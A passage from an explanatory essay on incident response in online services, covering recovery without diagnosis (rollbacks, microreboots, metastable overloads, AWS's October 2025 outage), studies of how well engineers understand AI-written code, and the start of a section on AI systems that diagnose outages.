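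Each participant also worked alone and had either all the relevant knowledge or none of it. Responders in a large company often have to combine what each of them knows, which takes time. An experiment with one person at a panel leaves out that time, so it could overstate how much a company gains when its employees collectively understand the system well.

Computer-controlled factories have more in common with online services than a toy panel does. *Difficulties in Troubleshooting Automated Manufacturing Systems* (1990) reports a study in which expert maintenance staff had trouble collecting background information, testing their hypotheses, attempting repairs and forming beliefs about the cause of a failure. The recommendations included changes to plant management and to the control hardware and software. If experts are slow because they can't get the information they need, teaching them more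 about the machinery will be of limited help.

A direct test would need a working copy of an online service in which researchers could safely create faults. They could randomly assign engineers to study how the service's programs interact, to practise a search method, or to split the same amount of time between the two, and then time them on faults that none of them had seen. Making the symptoms realistic would be the hard part. *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975) describes a similar difficulty in industrial plants, where the signals operators read were harder to simulate faithfully than the responses they make. In an online service, researchers could easily copy the command that restarts a program, but they would also have to reproduce the confusing mixture of graphs and log entries that the activity of millions of real customers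 produces.

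## When can a service be restored without being understood?

The experiments with control panels and programs measured how fast people found faults, but responders may be able to end an outage without finding the fault. Engineers have a few standard actions that work against many kinds of failure, and roughly four-fifths of the Microsoft Teams incidents described earlier ended without a fix to code or configuration. If most outages can end this way, accurate mental models may save less time than the experiments suggest.

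### Acting before understanding

In *The Human Toll of Incidents & Ways To Mitigate It*, a conference talk published in June 2026, Lexmond describes an incident he helped to cause. He had approved a colleague's change to one of their company's services. About ten minutes after the change went live, another team lost the measurements it used to balance traffic between regions, so some regions were overloaded while others were idle. Lexmond suspected the change and asked for it to be rolled back "just in case", without working out how it could have caused the loss. The incident was over in about half an hour. Part of that time was spent finding someone who could use the new rollback tool, because Lexmond couldn't.

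Hochstein considers restoring service without understanding the failure to be the main difference between incident response and ordinary debugging. Responders undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than a programmer would accept, and they add capacity or block troublesome traffic before anyone knows the cause. Five such actions are especially common.

| Action | What the responder does | What they must know to use it safely |
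|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Returns code or settings to an earlier version | Which version worked, and whether it can read data that the newer one has written |
| Failover | Sends traffic to other machines or another data centre | Whether the others have spare capacity and the same data |
| Restart | Stops a program and starts it afresh | Whether it keeps anything important only in memory |
| Load shedding | Turns away or slows down some requests | Which requests matter least, and how far the load has to fall |
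| Switching off a feature | Disables one function with a setting | What else depends on that function |

None of these requires the responder to know the cause, and it often makes sense to try one first. Suppose that finding and fixing a fault would take 40 minutes, and that a restart takes two minutes and has a 50% chance of ending the outage. Restarting first gives an average outage of 2 + (0.5 × 40) = 22 minutes. It would shorten the average outage as long as the restart's chance of success was above 2 ÷ 40, or 5%.

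But a restart can also do harm. If it has a 3% chance of destroying data and adding ten hours to the outage, the average outage rises by 18 minutes to 40, which is no better than starting with the diagnosis. So a responder can act without knowing the cause, but needs a good idea of how dangerous the action is.

Some actions require more understanding than these standard ones but less than a full diagnosis. In Bluesky's outage of April 2026, a program opened so many connections at once that it ran out of port numbers, which computers use to tell connections apart. Knowing this was enough for engineers to restore the service. They had the program choose a random local address for each connection, since each address had its own supply of port numbers. They had not yet found the true cause, a new internal service that was asking for 15,000 to 20,000 items in a single request.

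### Building software that can restart at any moment

In the early 2000s, Armando Fox, David Patterson and colleagues started a research programme on quick recovery, which they called recovery-oriented computing. Fox's *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* page lists its main papers. They reasoned that all software fails sometimes, so engineers should work on recovering faster as well as on failing less often. A service that runs for 720 hours between failures and takes an hour to recover is available 720 ÷ 721 of the time, or 99.86%. Halving the recovery time raises this to 99.93%, and so does halving the failure rate.

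One of their ideas was crash-only software. Engineers can abruptly stop all or part of it at any time, and it recovers quickly. Its designers divide a program into small components that don't access one another's memory. They keep all important data outside the components, in databases and similar stores, and make each component retry a request if the component it is calling is restarting. An engineer can then restart one component while the rest of the program keeps running. The researchers called this a microreboot.

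In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested automatic restarts on eBid, an imitation of the auction site eBay that they had converted to a crash-only design. They simulated 500 customers and injected faults. Each time a request failed, a recovery program raised the score of every component the request had passed through. When a component's score grew high enough, the program restarted it. If that didn't help, the program restarted larger and larger parts of the system, up to the whole operating system, and called a person only if those restarts failed too. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) describes the same approach of recovering the smallest part first.

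In one test with three faults, 11,752 requests failed when the recovery program restarted the entire server process each time, and 233 failed when it restarted only components. Restarting the process took about 19 seconds, while restarting a component or a group of interdependent components took 0.4 to 0.8 seconds.

Diagnosis is less worthwhile when restarts do so little damage. A microreboot made an average of 78 requests fail. When the researchers put a fault in the busiest component and waited before acting, 102 requests failed in the first second alone, so delaying by one second to diagnose the fault did more damage than trying a microreboot. Fifty microreboots would lose about 3,900 requests, roughly as many as one restart of the whole process, so the recovery program could choose wrongly 49 times out of 50 without leaving customers worse off than a full restart would.

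Failover could cause delays that a microreboot avoided. When a pair of servers was under twice the usual load and one had to restart its whole process, the other took over its traffic, and 3,227 requests took longer than eight seconds, compared with three when a microreboot was used. In a group of eight servers, the difference almost vanished because the other seven shared the extra work. A responder deciding whether to fail over needs to know how much spare capacity the remaining servers have.

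eBid recovered from 19 of the 26 kinds of fault with component restarts at most, and two of those 19 cleared up without any restart. It is hard to say how well this represents real outages. The researchers chose the faults on the advice of colleagues in industry, because they could find no systematic study of what goes wrong in such systems and companies would not let them test real applications. They also tested only one application, and they knew its structure thoroughly. A responder at Roblox or Google deals with many programs that affect one another, and restarting them can cause new trouble, as it did in Google's 2025 outage.

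The recovery program could restore eBid with almost no diagnosis of the fault because the researchers already understood how eBid worked. They had worked out where it kept its data, which components had to restart together, and which requests a customer's browser could safely repeat, such as searches. Repeating a bid or a payment might do harm. Without this preparation, restarting the components of an ordinary application could lose or corrupt its data.

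### Writing down what experts know

Few companies have rebuilt all their software so that anyone can restart any part of it. With less work, experts can spare responders the diagnosis by writing down what to do. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Microsoft maintain more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, which over 60,000 people use each month. It also reports that, in the two most severe classes of incident of those studied, mitigation was about 2.3 times faster when an incident was linked to a guide.

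As with Microsoft's generative AI incidents, the guides may not have caused the difference, because they tend to cover familiar problems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that guides have no effect and that a familiar incident takes 40 minutes and an unfamiliar one 160. If 90% of incidents with guides are familiar, but only a third of those without guides are, the average times are 52 and 120 minutes. Incidents with guides would then end 2.3 times faster solely because more of them are familiar.

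The real effect could also be larger than it looks if teams write guides mainly for the problems that give them the most trouble. We can't tell, because Unnikrishnan and colleagues do not report how familiar the incidents were, how many they compared or how long they lasted. A fairer test would compare the same kind of incident before and after someone wrote a guide for it, or give the guide to randomly chosen responders.

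Even useful guides go out of date. In an internal Microsoft study, the most common complaints about guides were missing information (32%), broken links (13%) and incorrect instructions (11%). FixItFlow tries to reduce the work of maintaining guides by using a language model to write them from the records of earlier incidents. It must copy commands exactly as engineers typed them. Of 26 engineers who judged the results, 62% found them clear, 42% found them factually accurate and 19% were satisfied overall. The 2.3 figure appears to describe Microsoft's existing guides, so it is not evidence that FixItFlow's guides save time.

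Meta has turned investigation guides into programs. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which experts code the steps of an investigation as an "analyzer". When an alert goes off, the analyzer might check whether the errors come from one region, compare their timing with recent changes, and then run the analyzer of another service that the failing one depends on. The responder usually sees the findings on the alert page within a few minutes. More than 300 teams use the system, which runs about 50,000 analyses a day.

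Over a year, incidents serious enough for a postmortem took 20% less time on average from detection to resolution when responders used DrP than when they didn't. Somani and colleagues also compared each of eight teams before and after it adopted the tool, which removes lasting differences between teams. Based on the hours they list, the average time fell by 36% to 84% for seven teams and by about 7% for the eighth.

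These comparisons are better than the one at Microsoft, but other explanations are possible. Teams may have adopted DrP after an unusually bad period, in which case their averages would probably have fallen anyway. They may have improved their monitoring at the same time. A single very long incident could also have distorted a team's average. One team's average before DrP was 772 hours, or 32 days, so some of these incidents were clearly very different from an urgent outage that engineers work through the night to fix.

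DrP seems to let people investigate systems they understand poorly. Somani and colleagues say it has reduced experts' workload and allowed junior engineers to handle complex investigations. It hasn't removed the need for experts, though. The team had hoped to automate investigations completely, but found that analyzers were hard to keep up to date as systems changed and sometimes pointed to the wrong cause. DrP now mostly makes suggestions, which engineers check.

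### When going back is impossible

A restart or rollback restores a program but not necessarily its data. Candea and colleagues distinguished "resuscitation", in which eBid could serve customers again, from recovery, in which its database was also correct. When they introduced wrong but plausible values, for example by swapping two users' identification numbers, a restart often resuscitated the service but left errors that a person had to repair. Restarting the whole server process was no better. The errors were also hard to notice. Only one of the researchers' two monitors, which compared eBid's answers with those of a healthy copy, could detect that the amount of a bid had changed.

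Restoring a service without understanding the failure may be good enough for a while. Some financial institutions get their systems running and correct the records at the end of the business day. That works only if someone knows which records are wrong, which requires more understanding of the failure than restarting the systems did.

A migration, in which engineers change the form of stored data, can make a rollback dangerous. Suppose the online shop's new version stores prices in pence, and the migration converts every price in the database from pounds. When the new version fails, a responder returns to the old one, which reads 500 pence as £500. The old code ran correctly for years, but it no longer matches the data. The developers could have prevented this by planning, before the migration, to store prices in both forms for a few weeks so that either version would work.

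The tools for recovery may also depend on the service that has failed, as in the strange loops in the STELLA incidents. AWS (2021) explains in its account of an earlier outage that Amazon hosts monitoring, authorisation and other basic services on an internal network. A fault in such a network could disrupt the monitoring that responders need to find it.

### How an overload can outlast its cause

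Some outages continue even after engineers remove whatever triggered them. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave these failures their name in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A metastable failure begins when a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty release, overloads a system. The overload creates extra work, which keeps the system overloaded after the trigger is gone.

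In an invented ticket service, for example, the booking program can handle 100 requests a second, and customers place 80 orders a second. If an order gets no answer in time, the customer's app sends it again, up to twice. The booking program can't detect when an app has stopped waiting, so it wastes capacity on requests that have already timed out. Then a fault halves the program's capacity for a few minutes.

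| Stage | Orders admitted per second | Requests per second, with repeats | Capacity per second | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 80 | 80 | 100 | Every order gets a prompt answer |
| The fault occurs | 80 | Rises to 240 | 50 | Answers arrive too late, and apps repeat their requests |
| Engineers correct the fault | 80 | 240 | 100 | The service remains overloaded |
| They turn away half the orders | 40 | 120 | 100 | The service remains overloaded |
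| They turn away more | 30 | 90 | 100 | The queue empties and the repeats stop |
| They readmit everyone | 80 | 80 | 100 | The service runs normally |

The service can therefore run well or fail completely at the same level of demand, depending on what has just happened. A responder who turned away half the customers would see no improvement and might decide that load was not the problem. To recover, they have to admit fewer than about 33 orders a second, because each order may produce three requests. They can work out this limit only if they know about the repeats.

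Undoing the most recent change is less useful here, because it usually removes only the trigger. Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop as the root cause, since many different triggers can set it off. In a blog post about their paper, the engineer Brooker (2021) calls this view uncontroversial, although such loops can arise in far more ways than the paper lists.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that seemed to be metastable, including at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business in a decade. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers ended over 55% by shedding load, and sometimes by restarting machines to clear their queues. The failures most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one outage at IBM lasted more than three days.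 Companies tend to publish reports on their worst outages, so metastable failures may not usually last this long. The researchers also had to judge from incomplete descriptions whether a loop was sustaining each failure.

Standard actions often end these failures, but responders need to know where to apply them and how strongly. Huang and colleagues warn that engineers who change code or settings without understanding the loop can make the failure worse or cause another later.

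Companies also can't easily avoid the danger by design. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times its capacity. A company could stay safe by limiting the service to 300 requests a second, but each request would cost much more. Huang and colleagues point out that operators knowingly choose the efficient arrangement and have to guess how much load it can safely take.

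### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025 (Pacific time), its systems in northern Virginia began to fail, and the disruption lasted more than fourteen hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*.

The outage began at 23:48 with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs look up DynamoDB's network addresses through DNS. AWS updated those addresses automatically, using several copies of a program that worked independently so that one could carry on if another failed. One copy was running unusually late and overwrote new addresses with an old set. Another copy then deleted that set because it was out of date. DynamoDB still existed, but programs could not look up its addresses, and the automation could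 not correct the mistake.

Engineers had traced the problem to DynamoDB's DNS records by 00:38, after 50 minutes, though updates Amazon published separately give the time as 00:26. By 01:15, the engineers had applied temporary measures that repaired some internal tools needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored the DNS records by 02:25.

This ended the original fault, but more than four-fifths of the outage remained. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, uses a program called the DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) to manage the physical machines they run on. DWFM holds a lease on each machine, a temporary record that it must keep renewing. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the renewals failed and the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

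At 02:25, DWFM began to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished. DWFM put the unfinished work back in its queue and soon stopped making progress. AWS calls this congestive collapse. It closely matches the definition of a metastable failure, because the trigger was gone but the repeated attempts kept the system overloaded.

AWS says that this situation had "no established operational recovery procedure", so its engineers took care not to cause further problems. They tried several measures that AWS doesn't describe, then at 04:14 began limiting incoming work and restarting selected DWFM machines, which cleared the queues. DWFM had leases on every machine by 05:28.

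AWS mentions a missing procedure only for the collapse of DWFM, not for the DNS fault or the outage as a whole. It also does not say that the engineers failed to understand DWFM. They needed an hour and 49 minutes to arrive at the measures that worked, and a tested procedure might have saved much of that time. Those measures, load shedding and restarts, were ordinary, so the difficulty was presumably in deciding which machines to restart and how much work to hold back without making matters worse.

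Later stages of the recovery produced their own overloads. Once EC2 could start servers again, the system that sent them their network settings had a backlog, which it did not clear until 10:36. Meanwhile, AWS's load balancers were checking new machines that had not yet received their settings, so healthy equipment repeatedly failed and passed the checks. The extra activity slowed the checking system, which triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity out of service. Engineers noticed the problem at 06:52 and ended it at 09:36 by switching off the automatic failover, which required them to recognise that a safety mechanism was causing the harm.

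AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity this failover can remove, to adjust the flow of work to the length of the queue, and to add tests of DWFM's recovery. Its engineers can use these tests to study, during working hours, a situation that the responders had to work out at night.

### Does the responder have to be the one who understands?

Every safe shortcut in these examples depended on someone who already understood the system. The researchers who built eBid knew what a restart would destroy, Meta's experts knew which measurements to check, and Google's developers had built the off switch that ended most of the company's 2025 outage. A responder using their work needs to know only that the action exists, whether it is currently safe, and how to tell if it worked.

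This arrangement fails when nobody has foreseen the problem. Lexmond describes a second incident, early in his career. He restored machines by following the guide for a power failure, but they kept shutting down shortly afterwards. The trouble spread to other regions. After about five hours, the responders realised that recovering machines were crashing under the load they received, but they did not know why. They tried turning away requests. They cut off two regions completely, restarted them and let traffic back in, and both failed again. People who had built the system were on the call, and Lexmond remembers thinking that even they didn't understand it.

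One of its original authors, who had since moved to another team, then joined. He suggested making every machine report itself healthy, however overloaded it was. Until then, overloaded machines had apparently been reporting themselves unhealthy, which sent their share of the traffic to the rest and overloaded those too. The change took about 15 minutes to make, and the service began to recover within five minutes of its release. The incident lasted eight hours. Lexmond thinks it would have been much shorter if he had called the author in the first two hours, though he doesn't know how the author came up with the idea. His account is from memory, and he left out names and dates.

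So the person who understands doesn't have to be the first responder, but the responders must recognise when they need that person and be able to reach them quickly. If the author had left the company, the responders might have kept trying things for much longer.

Some of this understanding can also come from deliberate study. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how an engineer can model a service to predict when an overload could become permanent. Responders could use such a model to decide how far to reduce the load. Like a troubleshooting guide or a rollback plan, the model would need revising whenever the service changed, so the company would still need someone who understood the service well enough to notice when the advice was wrong.

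Recovery probably needs little diagnosis in a large share of incidents, particularly those that follow a recent, reversible change. That claim is much less convincing for the few incidents that last many hours, which can account for most of a company's lost time.

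## How well do engineers understand code that AI wrote for them?

The engineer who ended Lexmond's eight-hour outage knew the failing service because he had helped to write it. Companies have usually had such engineers, since anyone who writes a program learns something about it. When an AI model writes the code and an engineer only checks it, there may be nobody who has learned it by writing it. Recent experiments suggest that engineers understand AI-generated code somewhat less well than code they wrote themselves, but far better than code they have never seen.

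### Three kinds of debt

In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the essential part of a program is a theory in the minds of its builders. The theory includes what the program does, how its code carries out the builders' intentions and how to change it. In a large system, each developer holds only part of the theory. A newcomer with only the source code has to reconstruct much of what the builders knew.

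Margaret-Anne Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) applies Naur's idea to AI-assisted programming. She describes a team of students on an entrepreneurship course who built a product quickly but, by the eighth week, could hardly change anything without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey looked into it with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. In a February 2026 blog post, she pointed out that this can happen even when an AI model's code is easy to read. One team of students is weak evidence, and Storey does not say how much of their code AI had written.

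The invented online shop had all three of the problems she distinguishes. Technical debt, the most familiar, consists of shortcuts in code that make later changes slower. Cognitive debt is the gap between what a team understands about a system and what it needs to understand to do its work. Intent debt is the lack of a written record of the goals, limits and reasons behind a system.

| Debt | Where it lies | In the online shop |
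|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | The checkout can repeat a payment request without limit |
| Cognitive | In people's minds | The engineer who shortens the wait does not know how this will affect the payment program |
| Intent | In missing or incomplete documents | Nobody has written down that the wait is ten seconds because the bank slows down every evening |

Storey treats cognitive debt as a property of a team, since no one ever understands all of a large system. A long-serving engineer at the shop knew about the bank, so the team understood more than the engineer who changed the setting, and asking that colleague might have prevented the outage. Intent debt can be harder to fix. Engineers can tidy messy code years later, but a reason that nobody recorded may be lost for good. If an AI model had chosen the ten seconds, perhaps no one would ever have known why.

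Storey accepts that developers have always relied on libraries and copied code that they did not fully understand. But she argues that AI makes this gap in understanding grow faster and makes it harder to notice, because the code works and passes its tests. Her argument depends on a claim that experiments can test: the effort of writing code leaves people with at least a partial mental model of it, while accepting an AI model's code may not.

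### Searching for planted errors

The most direct test is a crossover experiment with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers, reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone, wrote another with the help of an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third task. The tasks were to remove the final line break from a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. The researchers varied the order and which task went with which condition.

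Participants did not know they would be tested on their understanding. Their code had to pass a set of checks before they could move on, so both pieces worked. The experimenter then planted four errors in each, such as by adding one to a number or reversing a condition. The code still compiled, but it gave wrong results or crashed. For the third task, participants received a ready-made solution they had never seen, with five planted errors. They had to find the errors without outside help.

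| | Code they wrote alone | Code they produced with AI | Code they had not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors they found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of their markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

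People finished about 20% sooner and found about 11% more errors (8.5 percentage points) on code they had written alone. They did much worse on code they hadn't seen before, where they also marked more correct code as faulty.

The last row comes from a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each condition while allowing for some people being faster than others overall. The model also adjusted for the task, the order and the participants' experience. People needed an estimated 22% less time per error in their own code than in code they had produced with AI (p = 0.043). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 38%, so the experiment gives reasonable evidence of a difference but an imprecise estimate of its size.

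The advantage of AI-assisted code over unseen code is much more certain. People needed 52% less time per error, with an interval from about 40% to 62%. All three differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison between self-written and unseen code. People took about 2.7 times as long per error in unseen code than in code they had written themselves.

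Skill made a larger difference than authorship. Each step up on a five-point scale of self-rated coding proficiency was associated with 37% less time per error. A strong programmer reading AI-generated code might therefore find its faults sooner than a weaker programmer reading their own code.

Participants who used the chatbot saved about ten minutes of writing, but they later lost half a minute searching and missed more errors. In a company, a minute lost can matter more than a minute saved, because engineers save the time during routine work and may lose it while customers are waiting.

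Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. They had written both in the same session. An outage may come months later, when the author has forgotten the details, so the lasting difference could be smaller. It could also be larger, because each task involved only one short method. Three participants saw little or no difference in code that small but expected one in bigger programs.

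In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues measured how heavily participants relied on the chatbot by how much of the final code came from its replies and how much of the task description they had copied into their prompts. People who scored high on either measure took longer to find errors, and those who scored high on both took even longer than the two separate effects would suggest. This fits Storey's claim about learning, since copying in a description and pasting out the answer takes little thought. However, people who found a task difficult may also have been more inclined to copy.

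Participants were partly aware of the gap. Before searching for errors, 12 of 33 said they understood the code they had written themselves better, 18 rated their understanding of both pieces the same, and three said they understood the AI-assisted code better. Ten admitted in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them had seen the tests pass and decided that the rest was "a problem for my future self." In a company with an on-call roster, a colleague may have to deal with problems in that code instead.

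### Why the experiments disagree

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that developers who could use AI while working with a new programming library scored clearly lower on a quiz about it. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could use a chatbot that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took the quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where one of the researchers works. The paper itself reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The chatbot group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the chatbot.

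The gap was widest on the debugging questions, although the researchers had not planned to compare question types. They think the group without AI became better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Five participants in the planted-error experiment similarly said they knew where to look because of mistakes they had made while writing code. If this is right, a chatbot that prevents mistakes also removes some of the practice that would help an engineer on call.

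Scores within the chatbot group varied widely. Four people who had the chatbot write everything averaged 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and were also the slowest. Seven people who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%.

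Two experiments in which people changed an existing application found no clear overall difference in how well they understood it with and without AI. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao, Shihab and colleagues asked 15 graduate students to add two similar features to a web application of 3,818 lines. The students built the first feature alone and the second with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they completed the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 when working alone. They scored 52% on questions about the application after working alone and 48% after using Copilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but answered only 5 of the 15 questions correctly.

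Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, studied 21 developers who were also modifying unfamiliar code, and again found no major difference overall. But the developers who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had the AI, and they struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned to another task.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent, which can edit a program's files itself. The agent users did better on the initial task but scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. Their early advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy to use.

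These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters asked about different code. In the planted-error and website experiments, people answered questions about code they had just produced, which is the code they would learn most about by writing it themselves. Qiao's students answered questions mainly about how someone else's application worked. They were largely unfamiliar with it in both conditions, and half an hour was too short to learn much about it either way, so using AI could not reduce their understanding much.

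The smaller experiments could also have missed a real effect, because a moderate difference often fails to reach significance with only 15 or 21 participants. Qiao and colleagues also had every student use Copilot second, when they already knew the application somewhat. This familiarity should have raised the Copilot scores and may have hidden some harm.

How people use AI probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which covers learning in general as well as programming, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Those given access to an AI assistant scored higher on a later test without it, and the gains were mainly among people who had asked it to explain concepts. In other trials, with 1,222 participants, people who had AI assistance did worse on later unassisted work, mainly if they had asked for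 solutions rather than hints.

Similarly, among students using Copilot, those who understood the application best looked back at the code about 11 times on average after writing some of it, while the others did so about twice. But in all these comparisons, people chose for themselves how to use the AI. More able people may ask better questions and check more carefully, so teaching everyone to do the same might help less than one would expect from the scores.

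### What engineers report about debugging

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by working engineers. Several of the writers say that when they hit a difficult bug in generated code, they have to stop and build the mental model they skipped earlier, which uses up some of the time they saved. Others describe systems in which small changes cause unexpected failures and attempts to clean up the code add to the risk. Some worry that a few people end up with all the deep knowledge of a system and so have to do the difficult work.

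One writer claims in an article that a ten-minute fix can become "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system. That would make recovery 24 times slower, but the review includes no measurements to support the figure. The same writer expects lost understanding to eventually raise a company's mean time to recovery. Because incident durations vary so much, this average would be a slow and unreliable warning unless the damage was severe.

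These sources cannot show how common such problems are. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they were bound to find people reporting problems. An engineer who has had no trouble with AI-written code has little reason to publish an article about it, and those who do publish may be unusually enthusiastic or sceptical about AI.

The writers also influence one another. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's blog post made the term better known, and many were responding to her. The researchers left out articles that merely restated her position. They also did not count how often each theme came up, so that readers would not mistake a pattern in blog posts for a pattern among engineers.

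### Engineers already run other people's code

On-call engineers have always looked after programs that colleagues wrote, often years earlier. Whether an AI model wrote the code may seem to make little difference to them, since a responder from another team doesn't know the code in either case.

The difference would come when that responder calls someone for help. The planted-error experiment gives a rough idea of how much help could be lost. Compared with people new to the code, those who had written it alone saved 55 seconds per error. Those who had produced it with the chatbot saved 46 seconds, about five-sixths as much. If that ratio held in a real company, the engineer who had prompted the AI would still be well worth calling.

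It may not hold for coding agents, which can produce more code than anyone reads closely. The website experiment suggests that it doesn't, and Shen and Tamkin also expect a greater loss with agents, because people spend less time working out what to ask. The chatbots in their experiment and in the planted-error experiment were much weaker than the AI tools available in late 2026. A better model might write code that is closer to what the engineer expects and so easier to understand. It might also need so little correction that the engineer learns even less. Oertel and colleagues consider both outcomes possible.

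It is also unclear whether engineers new to the code find it harder to understand when AI wrote it than when a person did. In the planted-error experiment, AI had generated two of the three unseen solutions and the third came from a public library, but the researchers did not set out to compare them. If AI-written code is more consistent and better documented, a responder who doesn't know the code might find it easier to understand.

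### Asking AI to explain the code

Responders can also ask an AI model to explain unfamiliar code when they need to. The two people who scored 86% on the Trio quiz had done this, and six participants in the planted-error experiment said they already used AI to help understand code. This could make it less important to learn the code in advance.

However, ten of the 15 students who used Copilot told Qiao and colleagues that it had not helped them understand the application. Some complained that its answers covered the lines they were changing but not how those lines fitted into the rest of the application. This may be partly because the students had 30 minutes to add a feature and weren't told to study the code. Those who understood the application least spent 24% of their time looking at Copilot's responses, about three times as much as the others, so reading more AI output doesn't guarantee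 understanding.

The reasons behind a design are harder to explain than what the code does. An AI model could read the shop's code and explain that the checkout waits ten seconds before repeating a request. It couldn't tell from the code alone that the wait is there because the bank slows down every evening, and it might offer another plausible reason. One engineer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues considers an invented reason worse than admitting ignorance. During an outage, an invented reason could send the responder to the wrong program first.

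### Reading code is only part of an incident

None of these researchers measured how quickly engineers diagnose a live system of many programs while customers wait. Participants in the planted-error experiment knew that the code contained errors and knew which short method to search. A responder often has to use logs and graphs, which none of the experiments included, to decide which of hundreds of programs to examine before she can read any code.

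The experiments also tested knowledge of individual pieces of code more than knowledge of how programs affect one another, and such interactions caused much of the trouble at Roblox and Amazon. Qiao and colleagues came a little closer to testing this by asking students what would happen if someone removed part of the application. The students whose work improved most with Copilot tended to see their scores on these questions fall, but the pattern was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

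Responders often restore a service without reading any code, so an engineer's weaker understanding of generated code could matter less in an outage than in these experiments. But it could matter much more if engineers who let AI write each program never learn how the programs interact.

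## Can AI do the diagnosis instead?

Engineers may not need to learn how their programs interact if an AI system can find the fault for them. In tests published in 2026, the best AI systems identified the cause in nearly every easy case and about half of the harder ones. They were less reliable at restoring the service afterwards.

Companies already use AI to diagnose incidents. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) lists products from Amazon, Microsoft and Resolve AI, and general coding agents that engineers have connected to the systems they run.

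### How an AI responder works

An AI responder is a language model connected to tools that search a company's records and sometimes change its systems. When an alert arrives, software passes it to the model with a list of these tools. The model outputs a search request, the software runs the search and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. This continues until the model produces an explanation, a proposed mitigation or both.

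In the invented online shop, an AI responder could start with the 18:20 alert about slow checkouts. It might compare the response times of the shop's programs, find that payment requests had tripled while orders had not, and retrieve the day's changes, including the one at 16:00 that shortened the wait. It could then recommend restoring the old setting, or restore it directly if the company allowed that.

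A model can't read all of a system's telemetry, the data that running software produces. Telemetry consists mainly of measurements, logs and traces, which record the path of a request from one program to the next. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, found that half an hour of telemetry from the systems they studied came to about two gigabytes, far more than a model can take in at once, so something has to select the evidence first. One agent they observed, which wrote its own search code, often left files unexamined and tended to settle on the first abnormal reading it found.

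Training gives the model general knowledge of common databases and networks. The rest of its picture of the system has to come from telemetry, source code, change records, maps of which program calls which, and notes on past incidents, so the picture is only as complete as those records.

Some faults don't show up in the failing part's own measurements. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty machine whose measurements look normal while the programs running on it slow down. An AI responder that looks only for abnormal readings would identify those programs as the cause. Wang and colleagues' software can trace the problem to the machine by finding that the slow programs all run on it, but only if someone has supplied a map of what runs where. The paper also describes a memory shortage that shows up in the logs but not in the measurements, and one of the three systems tested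 had no logs.

Telemetry also omits the reasons behind a design, such as why the shop's checkout originally waited ten seconds.

### What the benchmarks test

Researchers compare AI responders using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Three of the best-known benchmarks test different parts of diagnosis.

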